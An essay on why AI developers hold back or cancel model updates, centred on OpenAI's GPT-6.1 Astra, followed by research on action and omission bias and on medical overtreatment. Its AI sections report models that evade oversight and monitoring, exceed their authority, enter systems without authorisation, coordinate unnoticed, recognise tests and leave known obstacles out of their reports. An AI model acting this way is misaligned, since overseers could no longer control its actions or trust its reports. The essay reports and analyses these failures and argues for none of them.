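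Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like an absolute standard, but her evidence was a comparison with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra knowing that it sometimes tried to evade oversight, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Under a purely absolute standard, GPT-6.1 Astra could have been slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra and still have passed. The cancellation therefore suggests either that GPT-6.1 Astra was a good deal worse or that OpenAI gave some weight to the comparison itself.

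### How its successor scored

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation. It did not clearly outperform the incumbent on the measures that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially tests of agent work, but both were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the models' system card, lists these results among OpenAI's headline findings. The replacement was therefore also worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one aspect of honesty about its actions. The headline findings did not include a separate score for staying within scope, but the similar results on agent work suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched GPT-6 Astra there.

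OpenAI also changed which honesty tests it reported. In early September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered deception in coding tasks and after a search tool had broken. OpenAI's October 7 report on the updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna dropped the coding section and included one on "blocker deception", apparently about how honestly a model reports what stopped it from finishing. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section with the same name. OpenAI may have added a test because of what it found in GPT-6.1 Astra, or may just have renamed an old one.

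GPT-6.2 Astra had other regressions. OpenAI found it less resistant to jailbreaks, users' attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses. The model also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring. Mowshowitz expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow, so he argued that merely matching earlier alignment scores means losing ground.

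OpenAI may have been right to release GPT-6.2 Astra. The model was more capable, its omission of obstacles may have been a mild fault, and OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards so far. But the release rules out the simple explanation that OpenAI made its September decision under a rule against any regression in honesty. Either GPT-6.1 Astra's regressions were larger or more numerous, or by November OpenAI was willing to accept regressions like those it had rejected in September. Outsiders would need all three models' scores on the same tests to tell which.

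If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October, customers would have had it for 17 to 47 days before GPT-6.2 Astra arrived. At most, the cancellation deprived them of better writing and more independent work for that period. Skipping a release does less harm when the next candidate is weeks away than when it is a year away, because the current model doesn't have to last as long. Fast release cycles should therefore make it easier to skip a release.

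GPT-6.2 Astra may have been GPT-6.1 Astra with further training, in which case the September cancellation was closer to a delay. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, four weeks after the cancellation. The same day, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra. The shared version number doesn't show how much Terra had in common with the cancelled Astra.

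SecureBio's work also illustrates how developers usually respond when testers find a problem: they fix it and release the model. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without some of its outer safeguards, rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

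### Why OpenAI launched one and cancelled the other

In both cases the fault was closely related to the improvement OpenAI wanted. Training on ratings made GPT-4o more likeable and more flattering. GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent and more inclined to exceed its authority. This should be common, because training that strongly increases one quality tends to increase related ones. A test of the intended improvement therefore won't detect the fault, and may even give the model a higher score for it. In 2025 OpenAI had a measure of how much people liked the model, but not of how much it flattered them. In 2026 it had tests of both the benefit and the harm.

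The most important difference seems to be the kind of evidence available for holding the release. Someone who wanted to hold the GPT-4o update had to argue from experienced people's dislike of how it felt, against numbers that favoured release. Someone who wanted to hold GPT-6.1 Astra could point to two evaluations. A number isn't always better evidence than an expert's impression, and in 2025 the numbers were the worse evidence. But a number is easier to defend in a meeting, especially to people with a launch date to keep. A sycophancy score would quite possibly have stopped the GPT-4o update without any change in people's motives.

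Jain could also name the better version, GPT-6 Astra. Customers already have it, and it scored zero on a test of exceeding scope, so it is fairly natural to ask why they should switch. In OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o decision, by contrast, staff weighed good results against vague doubts about the new model. They don't appear to have asked the testers which of the two versions they would rather give to users, and the testers might have chosen the old one.

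The models could also do different kinds of damage. GPT-4o was used mostly for conversation, and OpenAI could restore the old version in a day. GPT-6.1 Astra would have worked on its own inside customers' computer systems, where an unauthorised action may be impossible to undo. Even if both updates had been equally likely to be flawed, releasing Astra would have required stronger evidence in its favour.

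Public pressure was also far greater in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the Hugging Face hack, apparently without the company realising. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its highest-risk work, and it expanded its monitoring. It later disclosed that agents had also entered government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most advanced models in the week before the cancellation.

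The European Union gained powers in August to inspect AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. In Washington, Representative Ted Lieu was pressing for a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down or suspend their models, according to a news story on his office's website. OpenAI made its announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

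In those circumstances, a new model that hid its actions and exceeded its authority could have been a disaster for OpenAI. In the formula for release decisions, scrutiny makes the company bear more of the harm, *L*, so it needs more confidence to release a model. Scrutiny may also have made cancellation attractive as proof of restraint just before a difficult meeting. Jain gave the Wall Street Journal an interview for its report on the decision, so OpenAI had at least decided to cooperate. The news might still have leaked first, since OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the report appeared.

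Pressure alone can't explain why OpenAI paused some of its work. Axios reported in August that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had insisted it had no need to slow down, days before OpenAI's pause. Both companies faced the same politicians and were preparing to sell shares to the public. Measured regressions, a named incumbent and heavy scrutiny together don't guarantee that a developer will hold back an update either, since all three were present when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

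Two cases can't show which factor mattered most, because all the factors changed at once. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had also promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, so by 2026 it had different rules as well as better tests.

### Other models that developers held back

These are the best-known other cases from 2025 and 2026, with GPT-6.1 Astra for comparison.

| Model | Main reason for holding it | What happened |
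|---|---|---|
| Meta's Behemoth, 2025 | Too little improvement | Meta did not release it |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Release would be irreversible | OpenAI released it in August 2025 |
| Meta's Avocado, 2026 | Weaker than rivals' models | Meta released it in April 2026 as Muse Spark |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability | Selected organisations got it; a similar model for general use followed in June |
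| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 2026 | Government request | OpenAI released it; ChatGPT users had it by August |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Hacking ability | OpenAI released it in stages from September 3 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Less honest and more likely to exceed its scope | OpenAI cancelled it; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |

Meta's two cases were about performance. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, its largest model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Some staff doubted that it was sufficiently better than earlier models to justify a release. A decision not to ship should depend on that comparison, although Meta seems to have considered it reluctantly, after announcing the model in public. The other model, Avocado, trailed the best models from other companies. That is a weaker reason to withhold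 a model, because it matters more to Meta's reputation than to existing users, who may be better off with an improved Meta model even if Google has a better one.

In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, a week before its planned launch to allow more safety tests. Aidan Clark, who led the work, called the model phenomenal but said, "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Headlines called the delay indefinite, but it lasted less than a month. The delay was sensible because an extra month of tests is worth more when a developer can't take a model back than it is for an ordinary chatbot update, and the existing model would stay available in the meantime.

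Anthropic worried that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so it gave the model to selected organisations to let them secure their systems first. In June, Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* introduced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

In August, after internal tests, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its framework. It expanded its safety testing and stopped internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios suggested a few days later that this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns. Four months earlier,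 Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview, so the claim holds only if slowing work on a model is counted separately from limiting its release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after its August announcement.

GPT-5.6 differs from the other cases because the reason for the hold came from outside the company. It is weak evidence of how a developer would decide on its own, but it shows that a developer can delay a release, despite the revenue at stake, when someone else has the authority to ask.

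Four of the seven models in the table eventually reached the general public, and Anthropic released a close relative of a fifth. The developers dropped only Behemoth and GPT-6.1 Astra, which had both compared poorly with something that already existed. The models that developers held back because of hacking ability, irreversibility or a government request were all ones they thought were good.

This pattern makes sense because a developer with a dangerously capable model can add safeguards, give defenders early access, and then release the same model. Safeguards don't help a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, so the developer has to retrain it or give up on it. Avocado is a partial exception because it came out even though it had done badly against rivals. Seven cases are too few for a firm rule, especially as journalists and companies chose which ones became public.

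The pattern also means that most of these cases aren't evidence that developers are willing to keep an existing model instead of shipping an update. Anyone who counts every safety delay as a decision not to ship will greatly overestimate how often developers make that decision.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may internally use a model that the public can't. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on internal use, and OpenAI staff were using the GPT-6.2 models before their release. The head of OpenAI's coding product described GPT-6 Astra as a competitive advantage during the weeks when outsiders couldn't get it. Withholding a model therefore prevents harm to customers, but the model could still cause harm through internal use.

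Internal use has advantages for a release decision. OpenAI used records of its own coding work to forecast how GPT-6 Astra would misbehave, which probably revealed things that fixed test questions would have missed. Staff also know the model is experimental. But the company gives such models access to its own code and computers, and the agents in the summer's incidents were OpenAI's own. An agent that exceeds its authority inside an AI company could do more damage than one that writes a customer's emails.

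Jain seemed to accept this. She said in a statement quoted by Ray that OpenAI wanted its work on models to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships them to users. Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra did not by itself determine whether staff could keep using it.

Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

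OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside a company doesn't make it safe. Neither company promised in its reply to keep any particular model unreleased.

The report is evidence that people close to these decisions now take the possibility of not releasing seriously, which is a change from the GPT-4o decision. It is weaker evidence of how many do, because "many" could mean dozens or hundreds, and worried employees have more reason than others to speak to a reporter. The concern had not stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the report, or Anthropic from releasing Claude Fable 5.2 about two weeks before it.

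The employees' concern also differs somewhat from the one about routine updates. They feared that a model might be too dangerous to release at all, even if it was much better than the current one. A company could respond by withholding its strongest model while still releasing smaller updates every few weeks, some of them worse than the versions they replaced. If internal-only models became normal, the company would get much of the benefit of a new model without launching it, so it would lose less by holding it back. But the public would lose its best source of evidence about the most capable models, because the developer would have no system card to publish and outsiders would have nothing to test.

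### What the public record leaves out

OpenAI's two statements about GPT-4o show how much outsiders' knowledge of a release decision depends on what the company discloses. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback, which would lead a reader to conclude that the company had made a technical mistake and fixed it. Only the longer post, published later the same week, revealed that testers had expressed doubts and that staff had considered withholding the update. Without that post, it would look as if nobody had considered stopping the launch, and other failed launches may look that way only because the companies never disclosed such discussions.

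Published scores can also leave out information readers need to interpret them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had changed some of GPT-6 Astra's results after launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said that the system card didn't always explain its tests properly and didn't give the number of questions in one internal hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a regression is real or due to chance. If two models each get about half the answers right, a 3-point gap between them could easily be chance with 100 questions, but is almost certainly real with 10,000.

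The reasons companies give for a hold are also hard to check, because outsiders usually can't test the model. A developer would rather say that its model is too powerful than that it is disappointing. OpenAI and Anthropic announced or confirmed their safety-related holds, which make a developer look responsible, while news of Meta's performance problems came from press reports based on people inside the company. The safety explanations may still be true. The released version of GPT-6 Astra, at least, was as capable as OpenAI had suggested.

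Published cases give a distorted picture of why developers hold back models. Suppose a company drops ten candidates in a year, eight because they weren't good enough and two for safety. It announces both safety decisions, and a newspaper finds out about one of the others. The public would then know of three cases and would think that safety accounted for two thirds of the company's decisions not to ship, when it accounted for a fifth.

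The largest gap in the documented cases is probably minor updates that teams quietly decided not to ship. A team might compare a small change in tone with the current model and decide to keep the current one. Such a decision would show a healthy process, but it would be too ordinary for anyone to write an article about.

The public record also omits bad releases that nobody noticed. People spotted GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend because it was so blatant that users shared examples. An update that made a model slightly more flattering, or slightly less likely to report that it had failed at a task, could go unnoticed until the next update replaced it. The record consists mostly of obvious mistakes and holds that were worth announcing, so it can't show how developers handle a candidate that is slightly worse than the current model.

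## Experiments on action bias: when doing nothing feels worse

Psychologists can test whether people generally lean toward acting by giving many people the same decision, changing one detail and seeing whether their answers change. The best-known evidence for action bias comes from football rather than from an experiment of this kind, and it is weaker than its fame suggests.

### Goalkeepers and penalty kicks

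In a penalty kick, a player shoots from 11 metres with only the goalkeeper in the way. The ball takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to arrive, so the keeper has to choose whether to dive left, dive right or stay in the centre before seeing clearly where it is going. *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) drew on recordings of 311 penalties from top leagues and championships. Three judges marked where each ball went and what the keeper did. Removing shots that missed the goal and a few on which the judges disagreed left 286 penalties.

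| Keeper's choice | Times chosen | Saves | Save rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dive left | 141 | 20 | 14.2% |
| Stay in the centre | 18 | 6 | 33.3% |
| Dive right | 127 | 16 | 12.6% |

Goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only 6.3% of penalty kicks, even though their save rate there was more than twice as high as when they dived. Kickers aimed at the centre 28.7% of the time. The keepers were experienced professionals with a lot of money at stake, so carelessness is not a good explanation for how rarely they stayed.

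Bar-Eli and colleagues explained the pattern with norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. The theory holds that a bad outcome feels worse when it is easy to imagine a better one, and that this is easier when the person did something unusual. Keepers normally dive, so one who dives the wrong way seems unlucky, while one who stands still as the ball flies into the corner seems not to have tried. If keepers dive to avoid feeling worse about a goal, diving stays normal and the next keeper faces the same pressure.

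To check this, the researchers surveyed 32 professional goalkeepers in Israel, 25 of whom considered diving more normal than staying in the centre. The keepers also rated how bad they would feel about conceding a goal after each choice. Fifteen gave the maximum rating to all three choices, and two others gave all three the same lower rating. Of the remaining 15, 11 said they would feel worse after staying in the centre and four said the opposite. A split at least that lopsided in the predicted direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The survey is good evidence that diving is the norm, but it only weakly supports the idea that keepers dive to avoid regret.

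### Why the save rates mislead

The save rate for staying is based on only 18 penalties. If two of the six saved shots had gone in, the rate would have been 22%.

The keepers who stayed also faced an unusual set of kicks. Ten of the 18 (56%) went to the centre, about twice the usual share. That may have been luck, or the keepers may have guessed from the kicker's run-up. In *Stop Guessing*, Bransen, Janssen and Davis (2025) call it unrealistic to assume that keepers and kickers choose independently, because some keepers respond to the kicker's movements. If these keepers did so, their 33% save rate partly reflects how well they read the kicker, and a keeper who stood still without such a clue would do worse.

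In the study, goalkeepers who stayed in the center saved six of the ten kicks aimed there and none of the others. Since 28.7% of all kicks went to the center, keepers who always stayed would save about 17% (60% of 28.7%). The same calculation gives 12% for diving left and 11% for diving right. This reduces the advantage of staying from about 20 percentage points to about 5, and the estimate for staying is based on ten central kicks. If keepers who stay really save 40% of central kicks, staying is no better than diving.

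Kickers would also adapt, as Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledged. If keepers always stayed in the centre, kickers would always aim for the sides, and staying would become a terrible choice. Both players do best by being unpredictable, in proportions that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing. If we treat the two sides of the goal as one option and use the study's save rates, this balance occurs when keepers stay about 13% of the time and kickers aim at the centre about 23% of the time. By this estimate, keepers should have stayed about 37 times instead of 18. That would be a mistake, but a much smaller one than if staying had always been the best choice. The estimate also depends on the same ten kicks.

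Singh and Mukherjee (2026), in *Replication: No action 'Bias' among elite soccer goalkeepers during penalty kicks*, concluded that diving is not suboptimal and frequent diving is not a sign of bias. FORRT's *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the result as "statistically successful but flawed". This seems to mean that the statistical pattern reappeared but didn't support the original interpretation.

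The evidence still supports the findings that professional keepers nearly always dive (94% of the time), that most of them think diving is normal, and that some expect to feel worse after standing still. It doesn't support the claim that they are making a large mistake. The dive rate alone doesn't prove bias, and neither would an AI developer's 94% release rate, unless we also knew how the alternatives would have turned out.

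### The opposite bias

Most early research found that people prefer inaction. In Kahneman and Amos Tversky's classic 1982 example, two investors each end up $1,200 worse off than they could have been. One switched to the wrong shares, and the other considered switching to the right ones but didn't. A large majority of people thought the investor who switched would feel more regret.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. In *Reference points and omission bias* (1994), Baron and Ritov describe one of their experiments, in which people imagined deciding whether to vaccinate their child against a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children. The vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Someone who only wanted the child to survive would accept up to 9 in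 10,000. Most people's limit was well below that. Among these participants, the average was about 5, and some would accept no risk at all. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000 and leave the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying from flu.

Uncertainty about who would be harmed made people more reluctant to vaccinate. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron found that people were less willing to vaccinate a child if the vaccine's deaths would fall on a particular risk group, even though the overall risk was the same and no test could show whether the child belonged to that group.

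Critics have doubted how far these results generalise. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether the vaccination studies showed a bias at all. People may have fixed beliefs about a child's death that they wouldn't apply to other choices. Stating a maximum acceptable risk is also an odd task, and simply choosing whether to vaccinate might give different results.

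In a story from the original 1991 study, John, a club tennis player, is about to face Ivan, a much better opponent who is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one version, John recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne. In another, Ivan orders the dressing himself and John says nothing. Of the 33 people who compared the versions, most saw no difference in John's behavior, ten thought he behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he stayed silent.

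Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated this with 313 Americans, who each read only one version and so couldn't compare the two. The study also used a second story, about a witness to a car accident. Participants still judged harmful acts to be more immoral than harmful omissions, by a little under half a standard deviation, and held the person who acted more responsible. But they expected slightly more regret from the person who had stayed silent. This may be because they tended to expect less regret from people who seemed to have meant the harm. An experiment on blame is therefore not automatically evidence about regret, or vice versa.

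*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. There was some sign that journals had favoured positive results. The bias was stronger in judgments of morality and blame than in decisions, so it seems to affect how people judge others more than what they choose for themselves. It could still affect choices at work, where people know that others will judge their decisions.

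### After a defeat

Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, noticed that the earlier stories usually left out what had happened before the decision, so the investors had no particular reason to change their shares. In real life, people often decide what to do just after something has gone well or badly.

The participants, students in the Netherlands, read about two football coaches. One fielded three new players for the next match and the other kept the same team. Both teams lost 3–0, and the students said which coach would feel more regret. Some students read that both teams had won their previous match 4–0, some that both had lost it 4–0, and the rest read nothing about it. The results combine three experiments, with 130 students for each version.

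| Previous match | Coach who changed the team regrets more | Coach who kept the team regrets more |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost | 31% | 69% |

The coaches' decisions and the final score were the same in all three versions, so changing only the previous result was enough to reverse the answer.

In one experiment, 75 students also rated how responsible each coach was for the defeat, from 1 to 7. After a previous win, the coach who made changes got 4.6 and the one who didn't got 2.9. After a previous loss, the ratings were 3.2 and 5.2. Once the researchers took these ratings into account, the previous result no longer helped predict regret. This is what we would expect if a loss makes people hold the passive coach responsible, and that responsibility leads to regret.

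A loss had this effect only when it suggested that something was wrong with the team. In another experiment, two amateur teams had lost either to other amateurs or to top professionals, and then lost again. When the first loss was to amateurs, 38 of 50 students thought the coach who had changed nothing would feel more regret. When it was to professionals, which gives an amateur coach little reason to rebuild the team, only 27 of 50 did.

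Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, refer to a successful replication of this finding and extend the idea to failing projects. They found that after bad news, people were drawn to whichever option was described as the action. They told participants that a rival had just launched a better product than the one their own company was developing. Some participants had to "take action" to keep the project going, while for others it would continue unless they took action to stop it. In the first experiment, willingness to continue averaged 57 out of 100 when continuing counted as the action, and 40 when stopping did. The difference was smaller in the other three experiments, and in one of them it could have been chance, but it averaged 0.37 standard deviations across all four.

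### How the two biases fit together

Action bias and omission bias are compatible if people mainly blame departures from what they expected. In most situations they expect others to leave things alone, so they blame the person who interfered. But they expect a goalkeeper to dive and a losing coach to change something, so they blame a goalkeeper or coach who does nothing. Bar-Eli and colleagues cite an experiment by Ritov and Baron that supports this directly. When people expected action more than inaction, they judged a bad outcome to be worse if it came from a failure to act.

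In four experiments with about 1,200 people altogether, Feldman separated three meanings of "expected": what a person has usually done, what others expect of them, and what most people do. The three had distinct effects on regret. At an AI developer, they will often coincide. For example, a team that has released its last five updates also has managers who expect a sixth and rivals who are releasing their own.

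This account is more useful for release decisions than the distinction between acting and not acting, because a release can be seen as either. Releasing an update changes what millions of people use, so it looks like an action. But once engineers have scheduled the rollout, the update goes out unless someone intervenes, so holding it becomes the action. Baron and Ritov report that people's apparent attachment to the status quo was largely a preference for omission. When keeping the status quo required action, people favoured giving it up. Schweitzer did find some attachment to the status quo itself, so a preference for omission may not fully explain the behaviour.

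For a scheduled launch, omission bias would favour letting the release go ahead, while Feldman and Wong's results suggest that bad news would make people want to stop it. Colleagues, however, expect a release whether or not the launch has a date.

Expectations don't fully explain action bias, and the results in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions* (Patt and Zeckhauser, 2000) point to a simpler motive. People who could help one of two sites chose to improve one rather than stop the other from deteriorating, even though it was arbitrary which site the question described as improving. Some also chose to make gains that required them to impose losses. People seem to like having a good effect on the world, whether or not anyone will blame them for doing nothing. An update with better medical answers and a few regressions offers this kind of trade, while keeping the current model only prevents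 a loss.

### Lucky outcomes and overlooked options

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to perform heart surgery that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the choice higher when they read that the patient had survived than when the patient had died, although the doctor had the same information in both cases. Because the same students rated several versions of a case, they could remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent, which probably made the bias look smaller than it is.

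Outcome bias can lead a release team to draw the wrong lesson. Suppose users need a developer to be 80% confident before it releases an update, and a team releases five updates at 57% confidence. About three will turn out fine, and people will probably remember those as good decisions. Outcome bias also makes a justified release look foolish when it goes wrong, which should make people more cautious. But when a team is right to hold an update back, people see no outcome that could make the decision look better.

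People may also fail to think of doing less. Adams and colleagues (2021), in *People Systematically Overlook Subtractive Changes*, asked participants to strengthen a Lego structure so that its roof could hold a brick. Each piece they added reduced their payment, and the best solution was to remove a single block. Only 41% removed it, but 61% did when the instructions mentioned that removing pieces was free. Many participants were apparently willing to subtract once they thought of it.

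The Lego experiment is more relevant to choosing what goes into a candidate than to holding an update, which isn't quite subtraction because the incumbent stays as it is. If one of twenty adjustments causes a regression, the team can add a safeguard or remove the adjustment, and the Lego result suggests that it may think only of the safeguard. Adding one is sometimes right, for example when the adjustment brings a large benefit, but the team can't compare the two options if nobody mentions removal. People in a launch meeting could overlook the option of keeping the current version in the same way, although Adams and colleagues didn't test that.

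### A prediction for teams whose job is to release

If people blame departures from what they expect, a team whose role is to release updates should find it harder to defend holding an update than releasing one, even when the evidence is equally bad for both. If a release goes through the normal process and turns out badly, the team has done what everyone does, but anyone who stops a launch has to explain why.

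This is an inference, because no experiment so far seems to have tested release decisions. Most participants in these studies were students or online volunteers. They usually judged people in short stories, such as a fictional coach, which is very different from sitting in a launch meeting with one's own manager.

A simple example shows how blame could affect the decision. Suppose a manager gets 2 units of blame for a bad release and none for a good one. Holding the update brings 1 unit either way, because nobody can tell whether it was the right choice. If *p* is the probability that the candidate is better, releasing brings an expected 2(1 − *p*) units of blame, which is less than 1 whenever *p* is above 50%. But if a bad release harms users four times as much as a good one helps them, releasing benefits users on average only when *p* is above 80%. A manager who is 65% confident that the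 candidate is better can therefore expect less blame for releasing it than for holding it, even though releasing it would leave users worse off on average.

Suppose a scandal has made everyone nervous, and a bad release now brings 10 units of blame. The manager then needs 90% confidence to ship and will hold some updates that would have helped users. The same manager can therefore show action bias one year and omission bias the next, without any change in personality. OpenAI's decisions fit this pattern, since it launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after a summer of incidents, though better tests would also explain the difference.

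The experiments with the coaches suggest that a developer will feel more pressure to ship an update if it has just lost customers to a similar rival. It is like the coach whose team lost 4–0, because people will ask why it did nothing if it keeps the incumbent and loses more customers. A small developer that has always trailed the largest companies should feel less of this pressure, just as students didn't expect amateurs to change their team after losing to professionals.

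After a harmful update, the wish to act could lead a company to try a quick fix instead of returning to the old version. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt before it began the rollback, which was a reasonable stopgap. It would have been a mistake if this partial fix had made the rollback seem unnecessary.

The main prediction would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could give experienced product managers the same mixed test results for an update. Half would read that the launch was planned for Thursday, and half that the team would meet on Thursday to choose which version users should have. If expectations matter, the first group should release the update more often. The researcher could then tell other managers how each decision turned out and ask how much blame the decision-maker deserved.

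### When avoiding blame is rational

People who show action bias may be doing what is best for themselves, not making a mistake as the word "bias" suggests. Hugo Mercier makes this argument about goalkeepers in Cognition and Culture's *The social rationality of footballers*. Spectators know that penalties are hard to save, so they forgive a keeper who dives the wrong way, but they are much less likely to forgive one who didn't move. Even if diving saves fewer penalties, it may be the best way to avoid blame from the coach, teammates and fans.

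Mercier thinks the same is true of kickers. No keeper in the sample he discusses stopped a shot to the upper third of the goal, yet kickers didn't consistently aim there. A high shot that fails usually misses the goal, and then people blame the kicker. When a keeper saves a low shot, the keeper gets some of the credit and the kicker's failure looks honourable.

Mercier's argument requires only that people judge failures by how they happened, whether or not diving is actually worse for the team. The experiments on blame support that premise much better than the penalty data do. But the argument is hard to prove for any particular person, because nearly any choice looks rational if we can decide afterwards what the person wanted.

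If release teams ship updates to avoid blame, teaching managers about action bias will do little good, because the manager who releases at 65% confidence already understands the situation and is protecting a career. Nicolas Baumard, replying to Mercier, pointed out that the irrational people would then be the football managers, who could change what they reward and blame so that players do what is best for the team. Mercier expected players to change their behaviour if the research became well known, since a goalkeeper who stood still might then escape blame. Senior managers at an AI company could similarly change what gets blamed by saying, before the test results arrive, that keeping the current model is an acceptable result, and then treating the first person who recommends it no worse than someone who launched.

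## Overtreatment in medicine: why doctors act when waiting is better

If a surgeon removes a man's prostate because of a small cancer and the patient lives another 20 years, the operation may have saved his life or may have been pointless. Nobody can see what would have happened without the operation, so nobody can prove that doctors overtreated him. Researchers can show overtreatment only in groups of patients, by comparing hospitals or regions, comparing trends in diagnoses and deaths, or running trials.

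### How researchers detect overtreatment

When hospitals treat similar patients very differently, some are probably treating too many or too few. The National Prostate Cancer Audit's *State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025) covered men in England diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2022. Among those with low-risk cancer, which is small and usually slow-growing, 7% had radical treatment (surgery to remove the prostate or radiotherapy to destroy the cancer). The rate ranged from 2% to 40% across 45 specialist teams, even after adjustment for differences between patients. An average team had about 120 of these men, so chance alone would rarely take its rate above about 14%.

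The variation alone can't show which rate is right, because the team at 40% might have been overtreating or the team at 2% might have been neglecting its patients. But national guidelines recommend monitoring for low-risk men, so overtreatment is the more likely explanation.

Overtreatment can also begin with an unnecessary diagnosis. South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It didn't include the thyroid, but clinics widely offered cheap ultrasound scans of it. New thyroid cancer diagnoses rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012, according to *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*. If the amount of disease hadn't changed, doctors in 1999 would have missed about 90% of the cancers diagnosed in 2012.

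A tenfold rise in a dangerous disease should have produced more deaths. If early treatment was saving people who would otherwise have died, deaths should have fallen. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found neither. Between 2006 and 2012 the diagnosis rate rose from 46.6 to 115.0 per 100,000, then fell to 63.5 by 2015, while mortality hardly moved. (These rates are higher than the other study's, probably because the two adjusted for age differently.)

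The pattern of diagnoses fits badly with the possibility that better treatment offset a real epidemic. *A decade of thyroidology* describes work by Ahn and colleagues showing that Korean regions that screened more found more thyroid cancer. People with high incomes had more screening, more diagnoses and more complications from surgery, yet people with low incomes were more likely to die of the disease. For lung cancer and stroke, people with high incomes had fewer cases and fewer deaths.

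Trials provide the strongest evidence, especially when patients don't know whether they had the treatment. Surgeons often trim a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, when a middle-aged patient has knee pain. *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for a degenerative meniscus tear* (Sihvonen, Paavola and colleagues, 2020) reports on FIDELITY, a Finnish trial of 146 patients with an average age of 52. Surgeons first looked inside each knee with a camera, then opened a sealed envelope to learn whether to trim the meniscus or pretend to. For the sham operation, they imitated the sounds and sensations of surgery and kept the patient in the operating room for as long as the real operation would take.

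These were the average scores before surgery and five years later:

| | Real surgery | Sham surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Meniscus symptoms (100 is best) | 56 → 84 | 53 → 85 |
| Knee function (100 is best) | 60 → 84 | 60 → 86 |
| Pain after exercise (0 is best) | 5.8 → 2.0 | 6.1 → 2.2 |

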